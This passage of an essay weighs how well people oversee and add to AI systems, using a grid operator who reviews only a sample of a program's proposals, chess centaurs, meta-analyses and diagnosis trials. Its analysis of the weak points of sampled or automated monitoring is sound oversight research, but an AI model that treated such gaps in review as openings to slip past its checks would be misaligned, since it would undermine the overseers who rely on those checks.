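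She, or her employer, has set the goal of keeping the lights on cheaply. She is also supposed to judge every result, but she judges fewer than half of them. For the rest, the program would have done the same thing if her approval had been automatic. She approves results quickly enough to keep up with events, but her understanding lags behind. Even though she has the final word, she may be closer to Licklider's humanly extended machine than to his symbiosis. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the same habit among people who oversee AI agents and approve plans they have not meaningfully reviewed.

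The two older designs offer her limited help. Licklider had his operator approve data that the computer picked out as relevant, which an expert can usually judge at a glance. Engelbart expected the computer's internal picture of a problem to be "nearly incomprehensible" to a person inspecting it directly, but he didn't think users needed to care how the computer stored things as long as it could display them in a form that matched their own understanding. This is reasonable for an architect looking at a drawing, who can see a misplaced wall, but the grid operator has nothing except the display itself with which to check its accuracy.

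She can have some control without checking everything. If she picks her 80 proposals at random and one of the 200 is dangerous, she has a 40 per cent chance of finding it. If five are dangerous, she has a more than 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. She can therefore learn fairly quickly that the program is unreliable, and switch it off. Sampling protects her well against frequent mistakes that she can reverse, but poorly against a single mistake that blacks out the region.

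If better tools cut each check to three minutes, she could do 160 in a shift. But if the program also became twice as fast and made 400 proposals, she would be back to checking 40 per cent of them. A second program could do the checking for her, which would help if the two programs seldom made the same mistakes, but she would need a way to find out whether they did.

Making the operator herself more intelligent might solve the problem that tools leave. If she could follow all 200 proposals as easily as a chess master follows a beginner's game, she would really be judging them. But her employer and the millions of people who depend on the grid could not follow her reasoning any better than she used to follow the program's, so they would have to approve what she told them without being able to check it.

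## Do people and machines together beat machines alone?

The grid operator draws a salary, and the program has to wait while she checks its proposals. She is worth employing if the grid runs better with her than without her. Licklider expected people and computers together to make the main intellectual advances until machines could do so alone. That interim can likewise last only as long as the person improves the result. After that, her checks delay the program without improving the result, and they make it worse if she overrules the program wrongly more often than rightly.

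### Two measures of a team's gain

Suppose a doctor working alone finds the right diagnosis in 70 of 100 cases, a program working alone finds it in 80, and the doctor using the program finds it in 76. Together they get six more cases right than the doctor alone, but four fewer than the program alone. Researchers call it synergy when a team outperforms the better of its two partners, which this team does not. The program would still be worth buying for a hospital where a doctor must make the decision, but a hospital that could let the program decide would get four more cases right without the doctor.

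If the doctor's mistakes are independent of the program's, both are right in 56 cases, only the program is right in 24, only the doctor in 14, and neither in 6. A doctor who could always tell which of them was right would score 94. To beat the program, she has to choose correctly in more than 24 (63 per cent) of the 38 cases where exactly one of them is right. The doctor who scored 76 chose correctly in 20 of those cases.

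If the program's accuracy rises to 98 per cent and the doctor's stays at 70, she has to choose correctly in more than 95 per cent of their disagreements for the pair to beat the program alone. She also has much less to contribute, because she is right and the program wrong in only 14 cases out of a thousand.

### Chess

Chess players have tested human-computer teams for longer than anyone else. In 1993, Vinge proposed that tournaments admit such teams. Programs could already beat almost everyone, but he doubted that people had worked much on using that strength to play even better. Letting computers into tournaments had encouraged AI research, and he hoped that letting teams in would do the same for intelligence amplification.

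Garry Kasparov tried something similar in June 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue. In León, Spain, he played six games of "Advanced Chess" against Veselin Topalov, and both men could consult a computer during play. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers had apparently cancelled out his advantage in calculation. No computer played alone, so the match couldn't show whether a champion with a computer played better than the computer alone.

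In 2005, two American amateurs running three computers won a "freestyle" chess tournament on the Internet that was open to people, programs and teams. Their competition included grandmasters with computers of their own. *AI in Chess* (2026) quotes Kasparov's conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone, and even to a strong player with a machine and an inferior process. One tournament is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, but the result suggests that people could still improve on the play of the engines of the time.

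The teams' advantage over engines alone didn't last. *AI in Chess* dates the end of the "centaur era", when teams did best, to about 2014. A 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, summarised in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), says that engines alone had passed the best teams by 2017. Counting from Kasparov's experiment, the teams led for about 16 to 19 years.

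Human-machine teams still play correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. An earlier champion, Hans Berliner, had 12 more wins than losses. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) reports that strong events now regularly end without a single win.

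Edwards used to win by looking further ahead than the engines. In one game a standard book recommended castling, and engines also chose it because it won a pawn. Edwards saw that it led to a drawn ending, and found a rook move that led to a winning one. In the world final, against newer engines, he manoeuvred for 37 moves to make his opponent advance one pawn. He thought he could force the next advance too, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules would have allowed a draw. The game was drawn. He thinks such long plans may be the main hope left for human players.

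If people still add anything, it seldom decides a game. But these draws don't prove that people add nothing, because a small advantage may never produce a win against good defence. A fair test would match Edwards and his engines against the same engines run by a novice, with equal hardware and time.

### Pooling the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and human-AI teams on the same task. The paper compared the 370 results using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. Teams beat people alone by 0.64 on this measure. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 74 per cent of people working alone. But teams did worse, by 0.23, than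 the better of the two partners working alone.

Results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the team beat them by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. Both outcomes occurred in one group's experiments, which used the same interface and pool of participants. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent.

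Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If they are right, people would stop being useful judges of a machine's answers at about the time the machine overtook them. That would weaken the case for Licklider's interim, the period in which he expected people and computers to work together.

The type of task mattered too. Teams lost 0.27 when the task was to choose among fixed options and gained 0.19 when it was to create something, such as text or an image. The gain rests on 34 results and could be due to chance. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI advised and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave the partners separate parts of the job, so the meta-analysis mostly tests one way of organising a team. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the experiments predate frontier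 language models and mostly used simpler systems that sort things into categories.

The same three researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments, reads them and extracts the numbers. Their October report, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Teams did better when the partners handled different parts of a job, though this may reflect the kinds of job that are easy to divide.

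The new analysis hardly overlaps with the old one, so their agreement is good evidence that the problem persisted after chatbots arrived. But the new analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which are published long after the models they cover are released.

### Diagnosis

Some of the most careful trials have used doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Some had only the usual reference tools, and others had GPT-4 as well. Having GPT-4 hardly helped the doctors, but GPT-4 working alone did far better than the doctors did.

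Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to fix this by changing how doctors and GPT-4 worked together. They instructed the program to analyse each case, compare its answer with the doctor's, criticise both and invite discussion. Seventy American doctors worked for an hour on up to six of the same cases. Some saw the program's opinion first, and others gave their own first. Graders who did not know where an answer came from marked the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps.

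| Trial | Doctors | AI alone | Team | Gain over doctors | Gain over the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 (medians, per cent) | 74 | 92 | 76 | +2 | −16 |
| Redesigned GPT-4, program first (means, per cent) | 75 | 87 | 85 | +10 | −2 |
| Redesigned GPT-4, doctor first (means, per cent) | 75 | 87 | 82 | +7 | −5 |

Redesigning the partnership seems to have closed most of the gap. The rest could be chance, because the figure for AI alone comes from 30 answers, five for each case, as Everett and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the paper.

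The program was supposed to form an independent opinion even when the doctor had answered first. In a sample of those cases, the program's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the program had gone first. The doctor's answer apparently influenced the program, which defeats much of the purpose of a second opinion.

Doctors can also follow the program too readily. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing the clinicians a visual explanation did not solve the problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed ten studies and found that the team did not always beat AI alone in those that tested doctors alone, AI alone and the two together.

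A team can do better if neither partner has to judge the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI systems made for over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than all-human or all-machine groups because people and machines make different kinds of mistakes, which tend to cancel out.

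A person who is less accurate than a machine can still improve a joint decision. Suppose two programs are each right about 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions, a doctor is right about 70 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote of the three is right about 86 per cent of the time. The doctor's vote matters only when the programs disagree, so she cannot overturn an answer they both get right. Replacing her with a third program as good as the first two would raise the figure to about 90 per cent, but only if its mistakes were also unrelated to theirs. Three programs that always make the same mistakes are no better than one. Whether the doctor is a better third voter than another program therefore depends on how similar the programs' mistakes are.

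*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar benefit when people and an AI rated the same material. People were less accurate than the AI, but combining their ratings with the AI's beat the AI alone.

### Forecasting, stock control and programming

In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) describes a pilot she ran with 30 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. She scored each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and multiplying by 100, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent for an event that happens scores 9, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 25.

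People without AI averaged 14.7, where lower is better, and four language models working alone averaged 5.5. The 42 people who used a model fell into three groups. Twenty-four mostly adopted its answer and scored 10.4. Nine used it to check a guess they had already made and scored 31.7, which is worse than always saying 50 per cent. Another nine reasoned back and forth with it and scored 3.8. Overall, the 42 averaged about 13.5, only slightly better than people without AI and far worse than the models alone.

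The score of 3.8 is encouraging, but nine people is a small group, and Ming sorted people into groups only afterwards, according to how they had worked. The two best models scored 4.6 by themselves, so working together improved on the better partner's score by less than a point.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* reports a clearer success. In this 2026 experiment, a standard formula recommended how much stock to order, and a person, a language model or both in turn could then adjust the amount. The team's average score was 0.534, about 10 per cent higher than the 0.484 for the better of the person and the model. So letting a person make the final decision does not always worsen a good machine's results.

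Programmers have taken part in much larger trials, but these mostly compare people who have AI with people who don't. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 26 per cent increase in completed tasks among 4,867 developers, which is a gain over people working alone. The figure doesn't show how many of the tasks the AI could have completed alone. Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't measure what people add.

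### What remains of Licklider's list

Licklider expected people to form the hypotheses. A diagnosis is one kind of hypothesis, and on written cases GPT-4 alone diagnosed better than doctors with ordinary resources. People do better at judging the machine's work, but mainly on tasks they were already good at.

Licklider also assigned unlikely cases to people. Microsoft's diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very difficult published cases, while doctors with textbooks and the Internet managed 36 per cent. Park (2026), in the Korean news site iNews24, reports the objection that these doctors were generalists, whereas hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams. Even so, people no longer seem to have an advantage just because a case is rare.

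A rare disease described in textbooks is different from a situation nobody foresaw. Ming's most successful forecasters left the data to the model and concentrated on what might intervene and what the market might be missing. Edwards's long plans also suggest that people can sometimes see something a machine misses. But people may not notice when the machine is missing something. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a trial in which consultants using AI worked faster on tasks it could handle, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct on a task just beyond its abilities.

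The experiments hardly test whether people are better than machines at setting goals and criteria, because the researchers chose the task and decided what counted as a good answer. This part of Licklider's list has not been refuted, mostly because nobody has tested it in a comparable way.

### Accuracy and authority

A person may have good reason to make a decision herself even when she doesn't make it more accurate. A program might predict better than any patient how long she will live with and without an operation. But she may prefer a shorter life at home to a longer one in hospital, and the choice is hers because it is her life. Nobody's wishes affect whether a scan shows a tumour. A doctor who relies on her own reading of the scan over a more accurate program's will make more mistakes on average.

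The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to emphasise that AI should assist a doctor's judgement, not replace it. In the *JAMA* essay, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI is consistently better alone, a doctor who is there to correct it will probably make care worse. Medical Economics notes that two of the four have business interests in medical AI, and that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Even if Emanuel and his co-authors are right about accuracy, that doesn't settle who should have the authority. Vaccaro and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a human-AI team's gain over the human alone still matters where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

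In the example of the doctor and the program, giving the doctor the final say on every diagnosis means four fewer correct diagnoses per hundred. A hospital might accept this so that patients have someone to question and a court has someone to hold responsible. Or it could let the program make the diagnosis and leave the doctor and patient to decide on treatment, with the doctor able to stop the program if something looked wrong. She would then have to stay skilled enough to notice, which may be difficult if she seldom makes a diagnosis herself. Researchers have already seen skills decline among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies.
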